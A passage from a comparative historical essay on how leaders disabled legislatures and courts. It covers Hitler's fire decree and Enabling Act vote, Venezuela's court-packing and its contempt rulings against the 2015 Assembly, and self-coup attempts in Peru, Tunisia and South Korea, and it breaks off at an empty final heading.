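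Papen's and Schleicher's governments both considered dissolving the Reichstag and postponing the election beyond the sixty-day deadline. *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter Papen und Schleicher*, a study of these emergency plans, starts from the premise that much was possible in the winter of 1932–33 that had been hard to imagine before. When Schleicher asked to postpone the election in January, Hindenburg refused. The election deadline was one of the few limits that presidential governments had not yet broken, and respect for it may have helped Hitler.

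According to Kirkus Reviews, Turner thought a military dictatorship under someone like Schleicher would have been bad but much better than Hitler's. His argument is therefore more about who would rule without parliament than about whether parliament would recover, and it is compatible with the view that the earlier erosion of democracy was important. Since 1930 the chancellor had depended on the president's confidence and hardly on the Reichstag's, which let a few of Hindenburg's confidants decide who would govern Germany. But decree rule was as far advanced in November 1932, when Hindenburg turned Hitler down, as in January 1933, when he appointed him, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind.

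### The fire decree

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January with only two other Nazis in his cabinet. Minutes printed by Morsey show which opponents worried him when the cabinet first met that afternoon. He could not adjourn the Reichstag without the Centre Party's support. Banning the Communists might give him a majority, but he feared it would set off severe domestic conflict and a general strike, and he thought it impossible to ban the six million people who had voted for them. Nobody at the meeting seems to have worried about the courts.

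Two days later Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. The decree suspended basic rights until further notice, and they remained suspended until 1945. No Reichstag was sitting that could annul it, and when the new deputies met on 21 March, Hitler's coalition had a majority and could block any motion to do so.

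The decree's second paragraph let the national government take over a state's powers if the state did not do enough to restore order. Papen had needed a separate order from the president to take over Prussia, but Hitler's cabinet could now do this in any state without asking Hindenburg. Within weeks it had put commissioners into nine states, including Bavaria, Saxony and Hamburg. Those states' delegates in the Reichsrat then voted as their new governments told them to.

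Morsey calls this decree the real constitution of the Third Reich. He thinks decree rule before 1933 had accustomed Germans to a parliament that did not legislate. But in his view, Hitler gained the power he needed to legalise a dictatorship only through the twenty decrees issued between 30 January and 23 March 1933.

### The arithmetic of the Enabling Act

The election of 5 March gave the Nazis 43.9% of the vote and their nationalist partners 8%. Together they held 340 of the 647 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws. Hitler wanted an act that would let his cabinet make laws by itself for four years, even laws that departed from the constitution. Because this changed the constitution, two thirds of all elected deputies (432) had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote in favour.

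Hitler's ministers used the familiar form of an enabling act to take much broader powers. On 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, proposed wording copied almost exactly from an enabling act of December 1923. His draft would have let the government take "measures". Five days later, the draft let it make "laws" that could override the constitution, and also gave the cabinet power over the budget and treaties. Stibbe argues that the centre parties of 1923 saw a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms as a way to protect democracy. The republic recovered from the acts of that year.

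Frick first had to make sure that enough deputies would count as present for the vote. All 81 Communists were under arrest, in hiding or abroad. If all 120 Social Democrats also stayed away, 446 deputies would remain, and only 15 more absences would stop the vote. The Bavarian People's Party, with 19 seats, could have supplied those absences alone. Frick therefore proposed a rule that counted deputies who were absent without an excuse as present, and let Göring decide who had an excuse. The Centre Party voted for the rule. Schneider thinks the Reichstag abandoned the constitution when it adopted this rule, before it voted on the act itself.

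The government did not need the trick, since 94 Social Democrats attended. The other 26 were in custody or had fled. With 538 deputies present, the act needed 359 votes and received 444. Göring wrongly calculated that it needed only 252, because he left out the Communist seats and took two thirds twice.

The next table shows what the result would have been if deputies had voted differently, using the party strengths that Schneider and Morsey give. In the last two rows, all the missing Communists and Social Democrats attend and vote no.

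| Case | Present | Needed | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes |
| The Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes |
| The Centre and the Bavarian party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails by 6 |
| Nobody under arrest, the Centre votes yes | 645 | 430 | 444 | Passes |
| Nobody under arrest, the Centre votes no | 645 | 430 | 372 | Fails by 58 |

The arrests lowered the number of votes Hitler needed by 71, but he would have won even without the arrests as long as the Centre supported him. On the day of the vote, the Centre could not have stopped him without the Bavarian People's Party, which was close to it and would probably have followed.

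### Why the Centre voted yes

Hitler met several times that week with the Centre's leaders, who at first asked only for a small committee that the government would keep informed. Brüning and others also drafted an amendment to restore civil liberties, for the nationalists to introduce. According to Brüning, the nationalists dropped it after 22 of their deputies threatened to join the Nazis. The Centre then asked Hitler for a letter promising to withdraw the restrictions on civil liberties in the fire decree. Hitler and Frick assured the Centre's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, that the letter had already been delivered, but it never came. Schneider, who doubts some of Brüning's timings, thinks this happened in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech, because the last two readings of the bill took only about four minutes together.

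The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff, in Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, examines three common explanations for the vote and finds each inadequate. The first is fear, since Nazi activists gathered outside the building and threatened trouble if the bill failed. But the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre, and every one of them who could attend voted no. The second is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. Yet Kaas had warned publicly in early March that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power, and a confidential party memo had discussed how Fascist Italy had treated its Catholic party. The third is that the deputies secretly agreed with Hitler, which is hard to reconcile with Brüning's remark that the act was "the most monstrous thing" ever asked of a parliament.

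Ermakoff thinks most Centre deputies were undecided and wanted above all not to stand alone. Each looked to the others for a sign of what the group would do. Kaas told them that the responsibility was too heavy for anyone to cast an isolated vote, and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". Three members, including the former chancellor Joseph Wirth, spoke against the act at the last party meeting. All 72 Centre deputies who voted then supported the act.

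This explains why the Centre voted as a bloc better than it explains why the party voted for the act, since the Social Democrats also voted as a bloc, but against it. Hitler had offered the Centre concessions. He promised in his speech to respect the churches' rights, and Schneider thinks he may also have promised to spare the party's members in the coming purge of the civil service. The Social Democrats' courage shows that threats alone do not determine how a party votes, but threats may still have affected the Centre.

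### What the years of decrees explain

The years of decree rule explain the tools Hitler used. He governed through Article 48 from the start, like his three predecessors, and he had the Reichstag dissolved before he issued his most important decree, so that nobody could annul it. He inherited the Prussian police from Papen, and the text of his first draft dated from 1923. Decree rule also left the choice of chancellor to Hindenburg and a few advisers, without which Papen's scheming would have had little effect.

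Three years of rule by decree do not explain how the deputies voted on the Enabling Act. If the decrees had taught politicians to regard parliament as dispensable, the Social Democrats should have learned this too, because they had tolerated Brüning's decrees through 1931, but they voted against the act. Some Centre members may have found it easier to give up lawmaking because Brüning, their own party's chancellor, had bypassed parliament for two years, but the surviving accounts of their last meetings are mostly about danger, conscience and party unity.

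It is also unclear how much a defeat on 23 March would have changed. Hitler told the deputies that he was ready to take a refusal as an announcement of resistance, and he already controlled the police in every state. The act did give him a claim to legality, which he valued. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, wrote the next day that they were now masters of the country "constitutionally" too. Civil servants and judges could treat the cabinet's laws as ordinary laws, and most legal scholars quickly explained away the act's limits. It was supposed to lapse if another government replaced the existing one, but when the nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June, lawyers decided that nothing important had changed. The Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)* page counts 986 laws made by the government after the act and seven made by the Reichstag.

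After the Enabling Act, only President Hindenburg could still have lawfully removed Hitler. The act left the president's rights untouched, including the right to dismiss the chancellor, and Hindenburg kept that right until he died on 2 August 1934. By then the cabinet had passed a law to merge the presidency with Hitler's office, and the soldiers swore their new oath to Hitler by name.

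## Venezuela from a packed court to a powerless legislature

The Reichstag's own deputies gave Hitler its powers, and he paid little attention to the courts. In Venezuela, the supreme court took away the legislature's powers, mostly between December 2015 and March 2017. By then one political movement had been choosing the justices for sixteen years. Its founder, Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the 1998 presidential election and held the office until he died in 2013.

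### The first two courts

Chávez began by asking voters to approve an assembly that would write a new constitution. His supporters won about 60% of the vote but almost all the seats, because the election rules dropped proportional representation. The constitution, which voters approved on 15 December 1999, created a new supreme court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice. Its five-member Constitutional Chamber could annul laws and issue interpretations that bound every other court. The constitution also required an open procedure for choosing justices.

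The assembly broke that rule before the constitution took effect. According to *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela* (Casal Hernández, 2020), the assembly issued a decree on the transition and provisionally appointed all the justices almost overnight. A year later, the newly elected National Assembly gave the obedient ones full twelve-year terms and replaced those who had shown some independence. The Constitutional Chamber, including some members whose own jobs were at stake, then ruled that sitting justices did not have to prove that they met the constitution's requirements.

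Even so, the court did not stay loyal to Chávez. According to Quico and Capablanca's *Crafting a Chavista Court*, many justices owed their seats to Luis Miquilena, a former interior minister and Chávez's mentor, and followed him when he broke with Chávez. In April 2002 military officers removed Chávez for two days, and that August the full court dismissed the charges against them. By then about half of the twenty justices sided with the opposition.

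The Constitutional Chamber still supported Chávez by three votes to two. In 2004 the electoral council rejected about 800,000 signatures on a petition for a referendum to recall him. The court's Electoral Chamber restored the signatures on 15 March. Eight days later the Constitutional Chamber annulled that ruling, although the constitution did not clearly place it above the other chambers. The petitioners had to collect the signatures again. Under pressure from Chávez's campaign, two of the Electoral Chamber's justices took their pensions eight years early.

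### Twelve more seats

In May 2004, three months before Chávez won the recall vote, the National Assembly passed a law that enlarged the court from 20 seats to 32. Quico and Capablanca think the government wanted a safe court in case it lost or won only narrowly. The law required two thirds of the Assembly's votes to elect a justice, but it also allowed a simple majority to do so if four sessions had failed to produce two thirds (Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán 2017, *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela*). A party with just over half the seats could therefore appoint whomever it liked after four failed sessions.

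With the new justices in place, the Constitutional Chamber annulled the 2002 decision that had favoured the officers. A commission of justices also began removing lower-court judges without hearings, which was easy because most held only provisional posts.

AS/COA's *Update on Venezuela's Constitutional Crisis*, a 2016 timeline, states that the judiciary had not ruled against the executive's interests in more than 45,400 cases since the 2004 law. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases mattered to the government. Casal Hernández also describes an exception, a 2007 ruling on income tax that led to a sharp dispute with the government's majority in the Assembly.

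The Constitutional Chamber sided with the government in several important cases. In 2007 it let the government take a critical television station, RCTV, off the air by refusing to renew its licence. Two years later it allowed a second referendum on ending presidential term limits, although voters had rejected the idea in 2007. When Chávez was too ill to attend his inauguration in January 2013, the chamber ruled that he did not need to be sworn in. After his death it let the vice-president, Nicolás Maduro, run for president while acting president, and refused to hear challenges to his narrow victory.

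Two other precedents were useful later. The ruling party lost its two-thirds majority in the September 2010 legislative election, so in December the outgoing Assembly quickly appointed nine justices, at least five of whom had been ruling-party deputies. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber gave itself the power to jail and dismiss opposition mayors who disobeyed its orders about street protests.

### Three weeks in December and January

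On 6 December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the National Assembly's 167 seats. Chávez's movement lost control of the legislature for the first time since he took office. With a two-thirds majority, the opposition could choose a new electoral council or call a constitutional assembly. The terms of thirteen justices were also due to end in December 2016, so the new Assembly would have chosen their replacements.

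The government prevented this by having the thirteen retire a year early. Two of them said in February 2016 that all thirteen had been pressured to retire, as the two Electoral Chamber justices had been in 2004. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán date the court's approval of the retirements to 14 December, but the newspaper report they cite is from 14 October. If the earlier date is right, the government began preparing for defeat more than seven weeks before the election.

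On 23 December the outgoing Assembly appointed thirteen replacements, as its predecessor had appointed nine in 2010. The ruling party had won only 98 of the outgoing Assembly's 165 seats, twelve short of two thirds, so it used the simple-majority rule from 2004.

A week later the Electoral Chamber suspended the election of all four deputies from Amazonas, a thinly populated southern state. Three belonged to the opposition and one to the ruling party. The evidence was a recording, circulating on social media, in which a state government official seemed to discuss paying people to vote for the opposition. The court called the suspension temporary, until it could decide the case.

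Two thirds of 167 is 111.3, so the opposition could not afford to lose a single seat.

| Deputies counted | Votes needed for two thirds | Opposition deputies |
|---|---|---|
| All 167, before the suspension | 112 | 112 |
| All 167, after the suspension | 112 | 109 |
| Only the 163 who could take their seats | 109 | 109 |

If the total excluded the empty seats, the opposition would still have had just enough for a two-thirds majority. Nobody had settled whether to count those seats when the new Assembly met on 5 January 2016, and its next decision gave the court a reason to go much further.

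### Contempt of court

On 6 January the Assembly's new speaker, Henry Ramos Allup, swore in the three opposition deputies from Amazonas despite the suspension. Five days later the court declared the whole Assembly in contempt and all its acts void while the three kept their seats. They withdrew on 13 January, and the next day the court lifted the contempt ruling.

Obeying the court did not give the Assembly its powers back. A president could ask the Constitutional Chamber to review a law before he signed it, and Maduro did so with almost every law the Assembly passed. The chamber annulled all but one, which dealt with mobile phones in prisons. In February it upheld his economic emergency decree although the Assembly had rejected it. In March it barred the Assembly from reviewing the thirteen appointments, as JURIST's *Venezuela high court bans national congress from investigating judicial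 appointments* reported. The Assembly could remove a justice only for wrongdoing and by a two-thirds vote, which it probably could not get with the Amazonas deputies suspended.

The Assembly seated the three deputies again in July 2016. On 2 September the Constitutional Chamber ruled that nothing the Assembly did would be valid until it obeyed the court. The chamber had punished individual mayors for disobedience in 2014, and now it applied the same idea to an entire legislature. Casal Hernández objects that a court may annul an act that defies a ruling, but has no grounds to cancel all of an elected parliament's other powers. In October the chamber let Maduro adopt the national budget by decree. The Assembly formally removed the three deputies in January 2017, but the court still refused to end the contempt.

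This suggests that the Amazonas seats were by then a pretext, and perhaps always had been. Ramos Allup gave the court grounds for its first contempt ruling when he swore in the deputies, but the justices annulled the Assembly's laws even while it was obeying the court. A more cautious speaker would probably have deprived the justices of an argument but would not have saved the legislature.

### Rulings 155 and 156

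By March 2017 the Assembly could not pass a valid law, but it still had a public platform, foreign governments took it seriously, and its members were immune from prosecution. On 21 March it asked the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of governments, to apply its charter on democracy to Venezuela.

The Constitutional Chamber replied about a week later with two rulings. In ruling 155 it called the Assembly's request a crime against the homeland, removed the deputies' immunity and gave Maduro sweeping powers over military, criminal and economic matters. In ruling 156 it announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or through a body of its choice, for as long as the contempt lasted. Ruling 156 came from a case about oil joint ventures, which the government could legally form only with the Assembly's approval.

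Most governments in the Americas condemned the rulings. The attorney general, Luisa Ortega, until then a loyal official, publicly declared that they violated the constitutional order. On 1 April the court issued rulings 157 and 158, which it called clarifications, and withdrew the most controversial passages. According to *Venezuela's Recent Constitutional Crisis* (Couso, 2017), this was less than forty-eight hours after the second of the original rulings.

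Couso calls the episode a failed judicial coup and concludes from it that even a captured court has to show some restraint, or it loses the appearance of impartiality that makes it useful to the government. Couso also concludes that strong foreign pressure can encourage the less extreme members of a government to object. Casal Hernández thinks the withdrawal was mere rhetoric, because the contempt ruling stayed in force and the Assembly got nothing back.

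They may both be right. By 2017 the government could easily stop the Assembly from legislating, but announcing that the court had replaced it still brought damaging pressure. Years of erosion had removed every institution that could lawfully annul ruling 156. The remaining pressure came from outside the country and from one official inside the government, whose objection mattered because she had been loyal.

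Retreating from the rulings did the government little harm. No justice lost a seat over them, and Maduro stayed in office with the same powers as before. With so little to lose, the government had reason to try even if success was unlikely. A quick retreat can therefore mean that the government had come to risk little by trying, as well as that someone could still resist.

### The Constituent Assembly

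Protests continued after the withdrawal. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán report that more than ninety people died violently at demonstrations between 4 April and 20 June, and that at least 500 civilians faced trial in military courts. The security forces obeyed orders, as Chávez had worked to ensure after the 2002 coup.

On 1 May Maduro called for a National Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution, as Chávez had done in 1999. Chávez had first asked voters whether to convene the assembly, but Maduro did not, and in May and June the Constitutional Chamber ruled that he did not need to. The election rules favoured the government even more than those of 1999, because they gave too much weight to some districts and reserved some seats for social sectors, such as workers and students, which voted separately.

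The opposition boycotted the election on 30 July, and the government's supporters won all the seats. The Constituent Assembly met on 4 August, dismissed Ortega the next day, and on 18 August gave itself the power to make laws. No court could review what it did. In November it passed a "law against hate", which prosecutors could use against critics. It sat until the end of 2020 without producing a new constitution. The National Assembly elected in 2015 kept meeting but could not enforce its decisions.

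The Constituent Assembly did what ruling 156 was meant to do, and the government faced more protests and foreign condemnation than it had over the ruling. But by then the government had removed the official whose objection had helped force it to retreat in April.

### A lost election and a captured court

Venezuela's decisive step, if it had one, probably came between 23 December 2015 and 11 January 2016, not with the rulings of March 2017. In that time the government and its justices filled thirteen court seats, broke the opposition's two-thirds majority and voided the acts of the legislature, the one national institution they had just lost. Caracas Chronicles' *When Did Venezuelan Democracy Die?* also dates the end of democracy to December 2015 and argues that "killing democracy was a decision", made because the government had lost an election.

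The timing supports that view. The government had no reason to attack the legislature during the sixteen years when it won national elections. When the opposition won the mayoralty of greater Caracas and several states in 2008, the government responded much as it later did with the Assembly, by moving powers from those offices to ones it controlled. The court very likely would not have declared the Assembly in contempt if Maduro's party had kept its majority.

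But many governments lose elections, and few can respond as Maduro's did. Bolsonaro, who had never controlled Brazil's supreme court, could not. Poland's Law and Justice party controlled the constitutional court but still gave up office, so a captured court did not make the attack on Venezuela's legislature inevitable either. Defeat gave Maduro's government a motive, and the court let it act without sending soldiers into the chamber or closing parliament by decree.

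It is less clear that the 2004 enlargement made the difference. The Constitutional Chamber had a pro-government majority before the law passed and had already claimed authority over the other chambers, so it might well have issued the same contempt rulings with the court at its old size. The enlargement mattered more for the Amazonas suspension, which came from the Electoral Chamber, which had ruled against the government as recently as March 2004. The simple-majority rule may have mattered most, because without it the outgoing Assembly could not have lawfully made its thirteen appointments.

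Without those thirteen seats, the government's supporters would still have had a majority of 19 justices. According to Caracas Chronicles, the court would probably have remained largely loyal to the government, but the president would have controlled it less completely. The appointments therefore protected the government from a loss it would not have begun to feel until a year later, when the terms ended.

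### The same institutions in late 2026

United States forces, not the court or the Assembly, removed Maduro, capturing him in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The Supreme Tribunal then ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. She had been the first president of the 2017 Constituent Assembly, and her brother Jorge leads the current National Assembly, where the government has an overwhelming majority.

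An intervening reform had cut the court back to 20 justices. Ten left in May 2026, and El País' *El Supremo de Venezuela se reorganiza con suplentes* (2026) interpreted the change as an attempt to end the influence of Maduro and his wife rather than to make the court independent. According to ABC Color's *El Parlamento de Venezuela abre convocatoria para postulaciones a magistrados del Supremo* (2026), the Assembly that month expanded the Constitutional Chamber to seven seats and the other five chambers to five each, returning the court to 32 seats.

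The Assembly abandoned that round of appointments after the government held talks in August with former deputies of the Assembly elected in 2015, whose acts the court had voided. The United States had encouraged the talks, and the two sides agreed to replace all the justices. A September law gave people from outside the legislature 12 of the 23 places on the nominating committee, according to Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección*.

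The Assembly will still make the final choice by a two-thirds vote, so the government can probably appoint its own candidates. At least 16 of the 20 sitting justices have applied to stay, according to Diario Las Américas' *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan*. They include the court's president, Caryslia Rodríguez, who upheld Maduro's disputed re-election in 2024. Casal Hernández, the scholar who documented the court's capture, is on an unofficial list of applicants. At the end of November, the committee expected to hand over its shortlist around 17 December (La Verdad, *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ*, 2026).

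Government supporters still control the electoral council, which the opposition could have replaced with its two-thirds majority in 2016. Venezuela has no date for a presidential election. Jorge Rodríguez said on 26 November that the talks had not dealt with electoral laws, according to Infobae's *Jefe negociador del chavismo niega que se haya hablado sobre leyes electorales* (2026). The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, still cannot run unless the comptroller general lifts her ban.

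## Seizures attempted without long erosion in Peru, Tunisia and South Korea

Venezuela's government had controlled the supreme court for more than a decade before it moved against the legislature. Some presidents have tried to seize power with far less preparation. If years of erosion make the final seizure less risky, such attempts should be rare, and most should fail.

### How often self-coups happen and succeed

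Between 1946 and the start of 2021, leaders attempted an estimated 148 self-coups, 110 of them in autocracies and 38 in democracies. In an article for Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile a dataset of coups, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the ten years before December 2024. There are many more democracies now than in the 1950s, so the risk to each has risen less than the number of self-coups.

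Researchers disagree widely about how often self-coups succeed.

| Who counted | What they counted | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grabs by elected leaders since 1945 | 46 | More than 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Action against another branch of government, in democracies | 9 | 4 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | The same, in dictatorships | 21 | 18 |
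| Zhu | Leaders' bids to extend their time in office, 1945–2023 | 83 | 64 |

The second and third rows come from Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*. They started from a large list of coups and removed the cases that looked more like ordinary coups. Their sample includes only nine attempts in democracies, so recoding two failures as successes would raise the success rate from 44% to 67%. Presidents succeeded in two of seven attempts, while both attempts in parliamentary systems succeeded.

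In a doctoral thesis, Zhu suggests that leaders often succeed in extending their terms because they usually move slowly and give their actions a legal form, which wins over elites and weakens resistance. This resembles the cost argument. But 37 of the 83 events are changes that let a leader run again, often by constitutional amendment. Many of these are themselves examples of erosion, so they cannot show whether erosion helps a leader who sends troops to parliament.

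None of these counts separates leaders who had spent years weakening checks from those who had not, so examining a few attempts that followed little erosion may tell us more.

### Four presidents facing hostile legislatures

| | Peru, April 1992 | Tunisia, July 2021 | Peru, December 2022 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier erosion by the president | Little, though he relied heavily on decrees | Little | Little | Some pressure on the press |
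| Courts | Working but widely distrusted | No constitutional court | Constitutional court's president opposed him at once | Constitutional Court three judges short |
| Legislature | Shut out by troops | Shut out by troops | Met and removed him | Met and voted to end martial law |
| Army | Backed him | Backed him | Refused | Obeyed at first, then withdrew |
| Public mood | Strongly in favour | Strongly in favour | President unpopular, Congress even more so | Hostile |
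| Outcome | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed in about two hours | Failed in about six hours |

None of the four presidents had a majority in the legislature. This fits political scientist Gretchen Helmke's argument, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, that presidents are more likely to attempt a self-coup when they cannot make deals with the legislature or wrongly believe they cannot. Ortega did not face this problem after 2011, when he had a supermajority.

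### Peru in April 1992

Alberto Fujimori, a university rector with no political career, won Peru's presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path guerrillas. His party held few seats in Congress. In 1991 Congress temporarily gave him the power to issue decrees on the economy and security, and he issued more than a hundred. When Congress began to revise the decrees and resisted his demands for greater powers against terrorism, he stopped seeking allies there.

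On the night of 5 April 1992 Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and suspending parts of the constitution. The constitution let a president dissolve only the lower house, and only after it had brought down three cabinets, which it had not. Tanks surrounded the Congress building and kept the members out. Within weeks he dismissed thirteen Supreme Court justices and every member of the constitutional court.

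After Fujimori closed Congress, its members met in private and swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president. The army ignored them, and polls in Lima showed large majorities in favour of what Fujimori had done. Nobody with the power to enforce the members' decision was willing to do so.

Foreign governments had more influence. The United States suspended much of its aid, and Fujimori promised the Organization of American States that he would hold elections. His supporters won a majority in a new, smaller Congress that November, and in 1993 voters narrowly approved a constitution that let him run again. Goldsmith found in an illustrative analysis that more economic aid after a self-coup tends to make competitive elections less likely. Peru seems to fit this pattern, although its elections did not restore the old checks. Fujimori stayed in office until 2000, with help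 from bribes to judges, legislators and television owners.

Fujimori's predecessors had also governed heavily by decree, so Peru's institutions were already weakened by 1992. But Fujimori had held office for only twenty months when he seized power that year, and he captured the courts only afterward.

### Tunisia's missing court

Tunisia built its democracy after mass protests drove out the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011. In January 2014, an elected assembly adopted a new constitution that divided executive power between a directly elected president and a prime minister who answered to a 217-member parliament.

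The drafters of Tunisia's constitution expected that a president might abuse emergency powers, and Article 80 set out what those powers were. The president could take exceptional measures if an imminent danger threatened the country's institutions, security or independence and prevented the state from working normally. He first had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament and inform the president of the constitutional court. Parliament had to remain in continuous session, and the president could not dissolve it. After thirty days, the speaker or any thirty deputies could ask the court whether the danger still existed, and the court had to answer within fifteen days.

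Tunisia's constitutional court had never been formed. It was supposed to have twelve members, with parliament, the council that oversees judges and the president each choosing four. A 2015 law made them choose in that order and required each of parliament's choices to win two thirds of all deputies, or 145 votes. Deputies voted several times from 2018 on, but only one candidate ever reached 145. Islamists and secular parties each feared that the other would control the court. The council and the president could not choose their members until parliament had chosen all four of its own.

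In March 2021 parliament voted to lower the threshold to three fifths, or 131 votes, if early rounds failed, and to let the three bodies choose judges in any order. President Kais Saied, a former lecturer in constitutional law who had won office in 2019 without a party, refused to sign the change. He argued that the constitution had required the court to be in place within a year of the 2014 election, so creating it now would be unconstitutional. Parliament passed the bill again in May with enough votes to override him. He still did not sign it, and there was no constitutional court to order him to.

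The deadlock over the court also left no one with the authority to settle disputes between the president and the prime minister, so their quarrel continued after Saied refused to swear in new ministers in January 2021. Nor could parliament remove a president, because the constitution let deputies bring the charge but left the verdict to the court's judges.

### Tunisia from July 2021 to one-man rule

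On 25 July 2021, with Covid-19 killing Tunisians at one of the highest rates in the world, crowds protested against the government and parliament. That evening President Kais Saied invoked Article 80 of the constitution, dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for thirty days and lifted deputies' immunity from prosecution. Many people celebrated in the streets. The speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, who led the Islamist party Ennahda, denied that Saied had consulted him. When he went to parliament in the early hours, soldiers and an army vehicle were blocking the gate.

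Suspending parliament plainly broke the rule that it must remain in session. Had there been a constitutional court, thirty deputies could have challenged the measures on 24 August, and the judges would have had to rule by 8 September. There was no court, and Saied extended the suspension indefinitely on 24 August. On 22 September he issued Decree 117, which let him make laws by decree, barred anyone from seeking to annul those decrees and set aside most of the constitution. It also abolished the temporary body that had been reviewing bills in the court's absence.

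Saied then removed the other checks one at a time. In February 2022 he replaced the council that oversees judges with one he could control. On 30 March more than a hundred deputies met online and voted to cancel his emergency measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. In June he gave himself the power to dismiss judges and dismissed 57. An administrative court suspended most of the dismissals in August, but the justice ministry did not let the judges return. Saied had also replaced the members of the election commission.

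Tunisia held a referendum on a new constitution on 25 July 2022. About 95% of those who voted approved it, but only around three in ten registered voters took part. The constitution let the president appoint and dismiss the government and gave parliament no way to remove him. It also provided for a constitutional court of senior judges whom he would formally appoint, but he had still not set it up by 2025. Only about one voter in nine took part in the parliamentary elections that followed the referendum.

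The administrative court resisted again before the October 2024 presidential election by ordering the election commission to let three more candidates run. The commission refused, and nine days before the vote the new parliament removed the court's power to rule on election disputes. Saied won with about 91% of the vote. In 2025 judges gave dozens of opposition politicians, lawyers and businesspeople long prison sentences for conspiracy against the state.

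Many of these acts are standard methods of gradual erosion, but in Tunisia most of them came after the decisive step. Saied carried them out faster than Chávez or Ortega had because nobody could block his decrees.

A constitutional court, which Tunisia lacked, would probably have made Saied's seizure of power harder, but might not have prevented it. He and his officials ignored the administrative court in 2022 and again in 2024, so he might have ignored a constitutional court too. However, he was in a weaker position in August 2021, when he still claimed to be acting under Article 80 and had not yet replaced any judges or election officials. A ruling against him then would have removed the legal justification that the army relied on to guard parliament.

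### Peru in December 2022

Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher who had narrowly won the presidency in 2021, tried to seize power as Fujimori had, but without the army's support. On 7 December 2022 Congress was due to vote on removing him, its third attempt in about a year. Shortly before noon he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, would rule by decree and would reorganise the courts. Peru's current constitution allows a president to dissolve Congress only if it has rejected two cabinets, which this Congress had not done.

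Ministers resigned within minutes. The president of the constitutional court called the announcement a coup, and the armed forces and police declared that they would not support acts contrary to the constitution. Congress met earlier than planned and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6. Removal required 87 votes, and only 73 members had voted to open the proceedings a week before. He might therefore have survived the vote if he had done nothing, so he is a good example of Helmke's president who wrongly thinks his situation is hopeless. Police arrested him the same day, and in November 2025 judges sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison for conspiring to rebel.

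Peru's institutions were not healthy in 2022, and Congress was even less popular than Castillo. In 2019 President Martín Vizcarra had dissolved Congress with the support of the public, the army and the police. He argued that it had in effect denied a second cabinet a vote of confidence, and the constitutional court later accepted this. Castillo had no comparable legal argument for dissolving Congress and much less public support.

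### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea had been democratic since 1987. Nobody had attempted a coup or tried to extend a presidential term since then, and no leader had declared martial law since 1979, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, won the presidency in 2022. Prosecutors raided news organisations that had criticised him, and V-Dem's score for the country fell, but he did not capture a court or gain control of the National Assembly, where opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats.

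President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. The accompanying order banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building while crowds gathered outside to oppose them. Members pushed past the blockade or climbed fences to get in, and at about half past midnight soldiers broke windows and entered the building.

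South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members, at least 151, demands it. All 190 members present voted to end martial law. LINKS's *South Korea*, an account from an activist outlet, puts the vote at 1:02 am, about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon announced at about 4:30 am that he would lift martial law, and his cabinet did so.

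Chin and Wright note that 18 of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party, and they attribute the failure partly to party leaders who united against him. The party mattered less in that night's vote, because the other 172 members were enough. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the country's democracy "barely survived", which seems fair because the Assembly would have fallen one vote short if soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190.

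Yoon's removal depended more on members of his own party. Impeachment needed 200 votes, including at least eight from them. The first attempt failed on 7 December after most of them walked out. A second motion passed a week later with 204 votes, which suspended Yoon from office and sent the case to the Constitutional Court.

South Korea's constitutional court had nine seats, but three had been empty since October, when judges retired and the parties could not agree on successors. Removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the remaining six judges could have kept Yoon in office. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president and refused to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen. The Assembly impeached him too, and the next acting president appointed two of the three. In April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon, finding that he had no legal grounds for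 martial law and had not followed the required procedure. The dispute over vacancies had nearly weakened the court during the crisis, and a similar dispute over appointments had kept Tunisia from forming its constitutional court.

### The trials that followed

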